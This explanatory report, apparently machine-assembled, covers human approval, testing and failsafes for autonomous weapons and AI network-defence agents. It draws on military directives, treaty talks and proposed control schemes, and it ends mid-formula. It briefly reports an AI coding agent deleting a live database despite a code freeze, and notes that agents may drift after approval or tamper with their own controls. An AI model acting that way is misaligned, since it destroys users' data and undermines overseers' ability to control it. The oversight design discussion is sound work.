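# Human approval, testing and failsafes for autonomous AI in cyber and military defence

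## What human approval, testing and failsafes are meant to do

Once activated, an autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a further human decision. Armed forces use such systems to defend bases and ships against missiles and drones, and companies and governments use them to defend computer networks against intruders. Much of their appeal is that they can respond quickly and to many threats at once. Russia sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or about 170 a day, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In cyber defence, AI agents are programs that plan a series of steps and operate other software to carry them out. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), sees them as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders.

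The same speed makes mistakes dangerous. A wrongful action is a defensive action against something that was not an attack, such as shooting at a friendly aircraft or disconnecting a healthy server. Organisations rely on three safeguards against such errors: a person approves the action, engineers test the system before anyone depends on it, and a failsafe limits the harm if the system still goes wrong.

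### Two attacks

Suppose twenty small drones, each carrying an explosive charge, attack a military base at the same time. The base has radar and cameras to find them, jammers to cut their radio links, and guns. A medical helicopter uses the same airspace.

Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner has to pay to recover them, starts on dozens of machines at once at a company that supplies a city's drinking water. Most are office laptops, but a few are servers that control the pumps. The company's security operations centre, the team that watches the network and responds to intrusions, can stop the ransomware spreading by cutting off a machine, an account or a whole segment of the network, which is called containment. The company's own backup program complicates this because it rewrites thousands of files every night, which looks much like ransomware to monitoring software.

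Both are coordinated attacks, in which many units or intrusions are timed to arrive together or to support one another. A saturation attack is a coordinated attack large enough to exceed what the defence can handle at once, so twenty drones would saturate a base that can deal with only eight at a time, but not a base that can deal with thirty. The limit may be people rather than equipment. A water company whose software could isolate every infected machine immediately is still saturated if each isolation has to wait for one of two analysts on the night shift.

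### The sequence of a response

Both defences go through the same five steps, and the safeguards enter at different ones.

| Step | At the base | On the company network | Where the safeguards enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Radar picks up small moving objects | Monitoring software registers files changing unusually fast | Earlier testing has measured how many attacks the sensors miss |
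| Identify | Software separates drones from birds and from the helicopter | Software separates ransomware from the backup program | Earlier testing has measured how often the sorting goes wrong |
| Decide | Choose which objects to engage, and whether to jam or shoot | Choose which machines to cut off | A person approves or refuses; a failsafe can hold a doubtful case for a person |
| Act | Jam or fire | Disconnect the machines | A supervisor can stop the action; a failsafe restricts where the guns point or how many machines go offline |
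| Check | See whether the drone has fallen and where | See whether the encryption has stopped, and what else has stopped with it | A failsafe undoes what it can; the results show engineers what to test again |

A system can automate some steps and not others, and what matters most is who makes the decision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on autonomous weapons, classes a weapon as only semi-autonomous if a person still selects what to shoot at, even when software tracks, identifies and ranks targets and times the shot.

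People usually describe human control of autonomous systems in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. For example, an officer must press a key before a gun fires, or an analyst must confirm before a server goes offline. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the gun fires or the server goes offline unless the officer or analyst intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene before the action takes effect.

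The term "out of the loop" is used in different ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, applies it to weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and contrasts them with weapons that an operator can monitor and halt. Under the narrower test of whether anybody could still step in, the officer is out of the loop if the drones are too close for the officer to reach the stop control in time, regardless of the manual and even though the software is unchanged.

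The human's role also depends partly on policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. An armed force could presumably change that by changing its procedures.

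### What approval should supply

Most proposals require a person to approve only high-impact actions, meaning those where an error would kill people, stop an essential service or be hard to undo. Examples are firing over the base, where a shell may hit the helicopter, and cutting off the servers that run the pumps.

A reversible action, by contrast, is one that the organisation can undo within a time it can tolerate. Cutting off an office laptop is reversible because a technician can reconnect it, and the user loses only a morning's work. An operator can also switch off a jammer, but a drone that has lost its link may already have come down on a barracks. Reversibility therefore depends on whether the effect can be undone, not just the command. It also depends on how long that takes, since a city can do without its pumps for an hour much more easily than for a week.

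The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to require human approval where the cost of error is high. Its examples are system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. It also advises that designers or operators, rather than the AI agent, decide which actions need approval. If the water company left that decision to its agent, and the agent mistook a pump server for an ordinary office machine, it would also wrongly conclude that no approval was needed.

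The approver is meant to add context, judgement and accountability. The duty officer may have heard the helicopter's crew on the radio, and the analyst may know that a colleague moved the backup to the afternoon, but the system's data may include neither fact. Judgement is needed because some choices are not questions of fact, and better detection software would not settle whether the company should stop the pumps for two hours to save its customer records. Approval also makes somebody answerable for the result, which is why the agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. Accountability is the easiest of these benefits to fake, because an officer who has no time to look at the screen can still be blamed for a decision they did not control.

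However, people can exercise judgement before the moment of action. US policy asks for human judgement over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can exercise such judgement through pre-authorised limits, which set in advance the actions, targets, places and times for which a system may act alone. For example, the limits might let guns fire tonight at small, low objects coming from the north, or let security software isolate any laptop but never a pump server.

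Limits of this kind preserve the commander's judgement and accountability, but the commander knows less about the situation in which the system acts. For example, a commander who signs the limits at noon does not know about a helicopter that takes off at nine that evening. How much this matters is a large part of the disagreement between the positions below.

### What testing should supply

Testing should give grounds for predicting what the system will do, including how reliable and robust it will be. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.

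At the base, testers might check reliability by flying known types of drone at the radar in clear weather and counting the misses. To check robustness, they would add rain, birds, decoys, jamming and a helicopter on an odd course. The water company can release captured ransomware on a sealed-off copy of its network, then run the backup program there to see whether the defensive software attacks it. Robustness is more valuable in both places, but much harder to establish, because testers must first think of the circumstances to test.

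A test result also applies only to the system as it was when tested. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety by more than a hundred contributors, points out that an agent which runs for long periods and retains information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. It therefore calls for monitoring during operation that does not rely on the agent's own reports. The five countries' cyber agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, giving them more access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and reducing both after failures.

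### What failsafes should supply

A failsafe limits the harm from a system's failure by stopping the system, restricting it or undoing what it did. The gun at the base may have a mechanical block that keeps it from pointing at the hospital. The security software may have a cap on how many machines it can disconnect in an hour, and a record of each disconnection so that technicians can reverse it.

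Stopping everything is the crudest failsafe. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM researchers, which starts by slowing the agent's use of its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. They also stress that the agent must not be able to tamper with these mechanisms. For example, a cap on disconnections does not constrain security software that can edit the cap.

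A failsafe puts a system into a safe state, a condition chosen because it does the least harm. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches and rollback that restore the "last known safe state". For the water company, that might mean the software can no longer disconnect anything, technicians reconnect the machines it cut off by mistake, and the pumps run under manual control.

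A failsafe should put a system into its safest available state, which may not mean switching it off. In their guidance on AI in industrial plants, the US and Australian cyber agencies call for systems that "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" (quoted in Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*). If an AI controls the guns defending a base, holding fire is the safe state on a quiet afternoon with a helicopter overhead. When twenty drones are approaching, holding fire may get people killed, and it might be better to hand the guns to a human crew while the radar keeps tracking.

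### Why one cannot replace another

Testing measures how a system performs across many cases, human approval is a judgement about a particular case, and a failsafe works even if nobody has understood the case. Suppose security software was right in 999 of every 1,000 trials. If it disconnects 5,000 machines in a year, and the year resembles the trials, the company should expect about five wrongful disconnections. That prediction is useful, but it doesn't show whether one of the five will be a pump server. A failsafe rule that prevents the software from disconnecting pump servers ensures that none of them will be.

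Errors may also occur together. If the software mistakes the backup program for ransomware on one laptop, it will probably do so on every laptop that runs the program, in the same night. The average from the trials is then a poor guide to the worst night, so the cap on disconnections is very important.

A failsafe does not make approval unnecessary either, because an operator who stops a gun after its first burst cannot undo that burst. Approval without testing is also weak, because an officer who reads "hostile drone" on a screen needs to know roughly how often that label is wrong. The five countries' agencies therefore advise against relying on any single security mechanism. Using several mechanisms helps less when they share an input. For example, a decoy that fools the radar also fools an officer who sees only the radar's picture.

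Speed affects approval first because approval is the only one of these safeguards that always adds a delay between deciding and acting. Engineers finish their tests before the attack begins, and an automatic cap or a blocked firing angle works as fast as the machine does. A stop button, however, works only if a person presses it quickly enough. If twenty requests reach one officer together, the last must wait for the other nineteen while the drones keep approaching. Bengio and colleagues say that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action, it becomes impossible for humans to approve each one. The cyber agencies advise using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which avoids the difficulty by keeping agents away from critical equipment such as the pumps. But an attack may force defenders to use agents for riskier tasks.

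There are three main positions on this problem. The first is that a person should approve every high-impact action, even under a saturation attack. The second is that systems should be allowed to act at once within pre-authorised limits while a person supervises and can stop them. The third is that machines should be allowed to respond without waiting for anyone. It draws on arguments like that of CSIS that human operators cannot process the volume of data or keep up with the pace of decisions in future warfare. The three positions disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: how much time a coordinated attack leaves for a human decision, when waiting does more harm than a mistaken response, whether people who approve machine decisions catch the errors, how far testing can predict behaviour against an enemy who adapts, whether failsafes still work under attack, and whether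 slower human decisions keep a clash from escalating.

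## The case for human approval before every high-impact action

The strictest position is that a person should approve every high-impact action, however many attacks arrive at once. Its main supporters are states and campaign groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, soldiers who argue from combat experience, security professionals who protect company networks, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

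Few who argue for human approval would require it in every case. The proposals in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict. They would still allow an automatic gun to shoot down missiles where no civilians are present, preferably with a person able to stop it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay about leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin, head of the Information Security Forum, accepts automated containment in the first seconds of a cyber attack.

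Under the ICRC's proposals, the gun in the twenty-drone example could choose its own targets over empty water, but a person would have to choose each target over a base where a civilian helicopter was flying.

### The laws of war

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions against such harm. The ICRC argues that applying these rules takes human judgement about each situation, which "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Defenders must follow the rules too, because the relevant treaty counts violence against an adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

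A soldier who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where, whereas one who fires a rifle normally knows the target. The ICRC therefore holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander must judge whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

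That is feasible for a weapon that only shoots at missiles, because a missile remains a military target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes.

The legal argument holds even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than any officer, because the officer still has the legal duty. But it doesn't establish that a person must approve each strike, since a commander might fulfil the duty by authorising limits beforehand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN expert talks, asked states whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

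The argument is also weak when applied to ordinary cyber defence. A water company that disconnects its own pump server may do great harm, but it has not committed violence against an adversary.

### Noticing what the system misses

A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers judge which it is by inferring intent from behaviour and surroundings, whereas software compares the image with learned statistical patterns. Ramos thinks more data would not solve this, because ground combat is chaotic and the enemy is trying to deceive.

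The experience behind the essay doesn't fit that argument well. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and a bullet and a ricochet wounded two Rangers. All the information had been consistent, and human judgement still failed. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. That is a good reason to give the person better information, but it doesn't show that the person should have the final say.

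Bad information can also defeat approval higher up the chain of command, because a person who sees only a target's label has little chance of correcting it. A US defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Yet early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

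The argument from context therefore depends entirely on the approver catching errors. If the approver has the same bad information as the machine, or accepts its recommendations without enough checking (automation bias), approval adds delay without improving the decision.

### Someone has to answer for the result

Ramos's story better supports an argument about accountability. Immediately after the shooting, Ramos told a superior officer that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

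When an autonomous weapon causes harm, it may be unclear who is accountable. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes accountability as spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, argue that this weakens a traditional deterrent against harmful actions, since it makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots concludes in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control".

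One reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon is already responsible for what it does. The ICRC agrees that people remain accountable for the attacks they launch, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that courts could enforce that accountability. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and when jamming has cut a drone's radio link, nobody may be able to establish what it detected or targeted, even afterwards. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the drone unforeseeably kills people under those conditions.

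Approval would help with accountability because it identifies a person who chose that target at that time. The approver doesn't need to catch every error, but does need a real opportunity to refuse. If the aim of accountability is to compensate victims or change how manufacturers behave, making companies liable, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants, might do more than adding an approver.

### One error, repeated

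Durbin's main worry about cyber defence is that errors in an autonomous system's data will compound, because the system uses the output of one decision to make the next. Durbin calls such a system "a single point of systemic failure" and wants human approval to be the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems or data.

Suppose the water company's security software mistakes the backup program for ransomware on 300 machines. If it disconnects one machine per second, all 300 are offline in five minutes. If an analyst has to approve each disconnection and takes 30 seconds, only ten are offline after five minutes, even if the analyst approves every request without checking it, and someone affected has probably called by then to report the problem.

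Approval therefore limits the damage from a false alarm partly by slowing the system down, even if the analyst misses the mistake. But an automatic cap of ten disconnections would do the same, and if the ransomware is real, either one leaves 290 infected machines connected. An analyst is better than a cap only if they can tell ransomware from a backup program. If they recognise the backup program in the first request, they can refuse it and stop the other 299 disconnections.

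Durbin wants the system to hand control to a person when its confidence drops or the stakes get too high. The second condition is safer, because software can misclassify a backup as ransomware with high confidence, and the first condition would not then trigger a handover.

### Two cases in Ukraine

Campaigners for a treaty cite two cases as evidence that autonomous weapons have already killed people. Both involved attack drones rather than defensive systems.

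The first took place near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, about two years before the Geneva talks of November 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing New Scientist, writes that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. He said of launching such drones at a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead". This account is plausible but disputed. A manufacturer has an interest in claiming that its product works, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August, citing experts, that there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

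The second case has stronger physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, the New York Times reported in August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software whose code they could read.

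The drone does not seem to have picked out its victims, although that headline suggests it did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station and had no link to it during the flight. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, aged 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

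The three apparently died because the drone failed to clear a building, not because its software mistook them for propane tanks. An operator with a video link might have steered around the building, or seen people sheltering and called off the attack, but one determined to blow up the tanks might have gone ahead anyway. The case better supports the accountability argument, since the people who programmed the drone chose a kind of object to destroy and could not see who was near it.

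### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the same issue led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even the best AI models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. He left open the later use of such weapons and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but said a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

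The two sides disagreed less about human involvement than about who should be able to require it. Amodei's reason for it was also narrower than the ICRC's. Better models and testing could resolve his concern about reliability, but not the ICRC's concern about whom a court should hold responsible.

### What supporters have won

The treaty campaign has worked mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and has 128 member countries. Before its members met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within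 two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 21 November the members agreed to start the "elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). No rule constrains anybody yet, and the agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

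In its August working paper, the ICRC objected that the draft experts had prepared for the conference did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. States had also removed a clause that limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and operators would need to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapons select targets and a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate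 a nuclear weapon.

A committee proposed these provisions, and the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. The provisions would not require human approval for every strike. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### When approval is a formality

The main objection to these rules is that "human judgement" is so vague that an armed force could meet the requirement with a formality. NOTUS points out that the Senate bill does not specify what such judgement would look like. At the UN talks, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

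The Pentagon's language shows how broadly the terms can be interpreted. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under its directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive also covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the claim can be true only if "in the loop" includes the decision to switch the weapon on.

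Supporters reply that the rules should specify what control consists of. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, which an inspector could at least partly check. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. A 2024 draft of the UN text classed weapons that need "only nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. The campaign group Article 36 supported that wording in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) because it would prevent armed forces from escaping the rules by adding a button for somebody to press.

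This deals well with bad faith, but it creates a problem for an officer who is trying to do the job properly. If twenty drones arrive and the officer has one minute to decide, each drone gets three seconds. If three seconds counts as nominal input, the system is autonomous, and the ICRC's proposals would forbid its use with a civilian helicopter overhead. The officer could spend ten seconds on each drone, but would then have time for only six of the twenty.

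## The case for pre-authorised action under human supervision

Supporters of the middle position would give the officer fewer drones to judge. The guns would fire by themselves within limits a commander has set in advance, and would need the officer's approval to fire at anything else. If the limits cover fifteen of the twenty drones, the officer needs 50 seconds for the other five and has ten seconds to spare. However, this calculation doesn't include the time the officer needs to monitor the fifteen.

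The United States already allows some defensive weapons to work this way, and researchers have proposed similar arrangements for security software.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense directive took effect in January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force, but doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

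The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Suppose a gun may fire only to the north of the base, and a drone that it is tracking crosses to the south. The gun must stop or get operator input. The rule works well for limits on direction and time, which a gun can measure, but less well for a limit such as "hostile drones only", because a gun that mistakes a helicopter for a drone can't detect that it has gone outside its limits.

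Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three each time. Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check how the weapon performed in realistic tests and whether engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy is likely to use substantially different countermeasures. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

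Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the reviews make. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk.

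### The exemption for saturation attacks

Some weapons that choose their own targets are exempt from the senior reviews. The main exemption covers local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise the weapon, which must protect a base with people in it or a crewed ship or vehicle, and may target only equipment, not people.

The guns in the twenty-drone example would probably qualify, since the drones are equipment, people live on the base and the officer has a stop control. The jammers would qualify under a separate exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. That exemption doesn't require a supervisor, even though a jammed drone may fall on a barracks.

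An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, its operators still need training, and the acquisition process must include a record of why the exemption applies. The exemption covers only the use it describes, so a commander who wanted the same guns to pick out soldiers approaching the fence would need senior approval.

The directive does not explain the exemption, but it presumably exists because an object flying fast towards a warship is rarely harmless and the crew may die if the guns do not fire immediately. The ICRC would accept such guns only where no civilians are present. The American exemption has no such condition and requires only an officer who can stop the guns, although the laws of war and the rules of engagement still apply.

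A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose a gun takes two seconds to turn towards the helicopter and fire, but the officer takes four seconds to notice and press the stop control. The officer can't prevent the damage, so the gun arguably isn't operator-supervised in that situation and shouldn't qualify for the exemption. The exemption relies on supervision even though it covers the attacks that leave operators the least time to intervene.

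Supporters can reply that supervising is easier than approving. The officer only has to watch for one helicopter, rather than judge twenty drones, and can block the guns from firing along its route before it takes off. This is a good reply for dangers the officer knows about, but not for an unannounced second aircraft.

The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The strict position gives less weight to the harm a defence causes by waiting.

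### A permitted domain for security software

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an autonomous system that defends a military network, let alone one at a water company. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose rules for such systems that they adapt from self-driving cars. A self-driving car has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The equivalent for security software is a set of permitted combinations of asset, time, data and response:

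$$ODD_{sec} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

Here $A$ is the set of asset types the software protects, $T$ the periods in which it operates, $D$ the levels of data sensitivity and $P$ the possible responses. The right-hand side contains every combination of the four. A company with four asset types, three types of period, three levels of sensitivity and five responses would have 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 combinations. The company chooses the combinations in which the software may act alone. For example, it could let the software isolate a laptop at any hour but isolate a file server only outside maintenance periods.

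Kang and colleagues give a sample domain for a company, which in simplified form looks like this:

| | Within the software's authority | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | Machines that run no live service; test accounts | Customer-facing services; privileged accounts on live systems |
| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and periods when staff may not change anything |
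| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Cancel every login in the organisation; change security policy for several organisations at once |

The limits can change with circumstances. For example, if there is a strong sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation (recent verified evidence about the state of the systems), the software may temporarily gain permission to isolate a live server that it must normally leave alone.

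The software is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** it proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible:** it acts alone, but only where it can undo the action within a set time, such as quarantining a machine for a few minutes.
- **High-impact:** it takes serious actions that a person authorised beforehand and must review afterwards.
- **Halt:** it stops work and keeps only minimal authority.

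Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move the software from one state to another, so it might isolate laptops on its own in the afternoon but only give advice during maintenance that night.

Kang and colleagues also propose to measure whether anybody could really step in. They define the intervention probability as

$$P_{int}(s, t) = \Pr[\text{qualified override within } \tau_O \mid s, t]$$

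which is the chance that a qualified person can override the software within a time limit $\tau_O$, given its control state $s$ and the time $t$. The company would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channels work and who is on call. Suppose that the water company stages 50 wrongful isolations at night, with a limit of two minutes, and the analyst on duty stops 40 of them in time. The estimate is 40/50, or 0.8.

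This is better than just stating in a manual that a human is on the loop. But the formula has no separate term for workload. If the company staged ten isolations at once and the analyst stopped only three, the probability of intervention would be 0.3, and the software would be out of human control most of the time. A company that measures intervention on quiet nights will overestimate how often analysts can intervene during a saturation attack, so its drills should simulate one.

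Kang and colleagues propose seven conditions that a company could meet to show that it took due care. It must declare the permitted domain and a list of forbidden actions. It must have people available to authorise and review high-impact actions in time. It needs independent evidence from simulated attacks and from "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions without carrying them out. It must keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, install safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline, and regularly rehearse overrides and rollbacks. It must also report incidents to a regulator by set deadlines, the first of which is 24 hours. The proposal does not give companies that comply legal immunity.

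### Letting reversibility decide

Kang and colleagues leave each organisation to choose which combinations to permit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests basing that choice on whether an action is reversible. An accountable person defines an "action envelope" of reversible actions in advance. The software may take these actions at machine speed, and people check a sample of them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and the software may not take it even if there is no time to wait.

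Ghanem cites a 2025 trial in which an AI agent that writes software deleted a live database, even though the user had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot, which supports Ghanem's emphasis on reversibility. The example also supports restricting access, since the agent could not have deleted the live database without being able to reach it. The supplier later separated development data from live data.

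Ghanem's rule also takes into account how severe a mistake would be, whether the decision can wait for human review, whether there is an independent check on the software's judgement, and whether an attacker can influence the software's inputs. Software may sort and rank alerts without supervision because this changes nothing on the network. It may block a suspicious internet address under supervision if the block expires automatically. A person must approve each scan of a live system for weaknesses, and only people may change the envelope.

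When there are many actions to check, Ghanem expects this arrangement to catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, because tired approvers stop looking. The article reports no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis. The comparison also overlooks that auditors can only have an error undone after the fact, while approvers can prevent it, so the hypothesis matters most for actions that are easy to reverse.

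The principle is much less useful for weapons. Ghanem acknowledges that extending the framework to physical systems would need separate work because their actions are often irreversible. Nobody can recall a fired shell, so if machines could take only reversible actions alone, the base's guns could never fire without approval. The American directive instead limits such guns by the kind of target and the presence of a supervisor.

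### A data migration that looks like ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply their scheme to a false alarm. Staff are carrying out an approved migration, which moves data in bulk, and many files on a critical server change their names. Security software mistakes this for ransomware, which renames files as it encrypts them. The software cuts the server off from the network, ends the users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's programs use to log in, which shuts down a service that customers use.

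The rules would have permitted different things:

| Rule | What the software could have done |
| --- | --- |
| Human approval of every high-impact action | Propose isolation and wait |
| Permitted domain, with a correct migration schedule | Propose isolation and wait, because migrations are outside the permitted times |
| Permitted domain, with the schedule missing or out of date | Propose isolation and wait, because the software falls back to the advisory state |
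| Permitted domain, with a schedule that wrongly shows normal operation | Wait for two approvals because the service is customer-facing, unless the exception for severe ransomware applies |
| Reversibility rule, with tested automatic restoration | Isolate the server at once while a supervisor can stop it |
| Reversibility rule, without tested restoration | Propose isolation and wait |

Two versions of the middle position therefore lead to different decisions about the same server. Ghanem would accept this mistake, if the company could reconnect the server quickly, in return for a fast response to real ransomware. The sample domain would have kept the service running, but it would also have let real ransomware run during a migration until somebody approved the isolation.

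The exception for severe ransomware is a weak point. Severe ransomware renames many files at once, but so can a migration, so the exception could allow the mistake that the ordinary limits prevent. Kang and colleagues recommend that the software require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. Renamed files and a connection to a known criminal server would be much better evidence than renamed files alone, because a migration wouldn't produce the connection.

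The example also shows how hard it is to sort actions into categories. Kang and colleagues list freezing a program's account on a critical system as a high-impact action, but in the migration scenario the software does this in the reversible state. If they can put the same action in two of their own categories, an administrator with several hundred actions to classify will probably do so too.

After an incident, Kang and colleagues would score how far the organisation that deployed the software is accountable:

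$$L = \alpha \cdot [\text{outside the domain}] + \beta \cdot (1 - P_{int}) + \gamma \cdot [\text{due care violated}]$$

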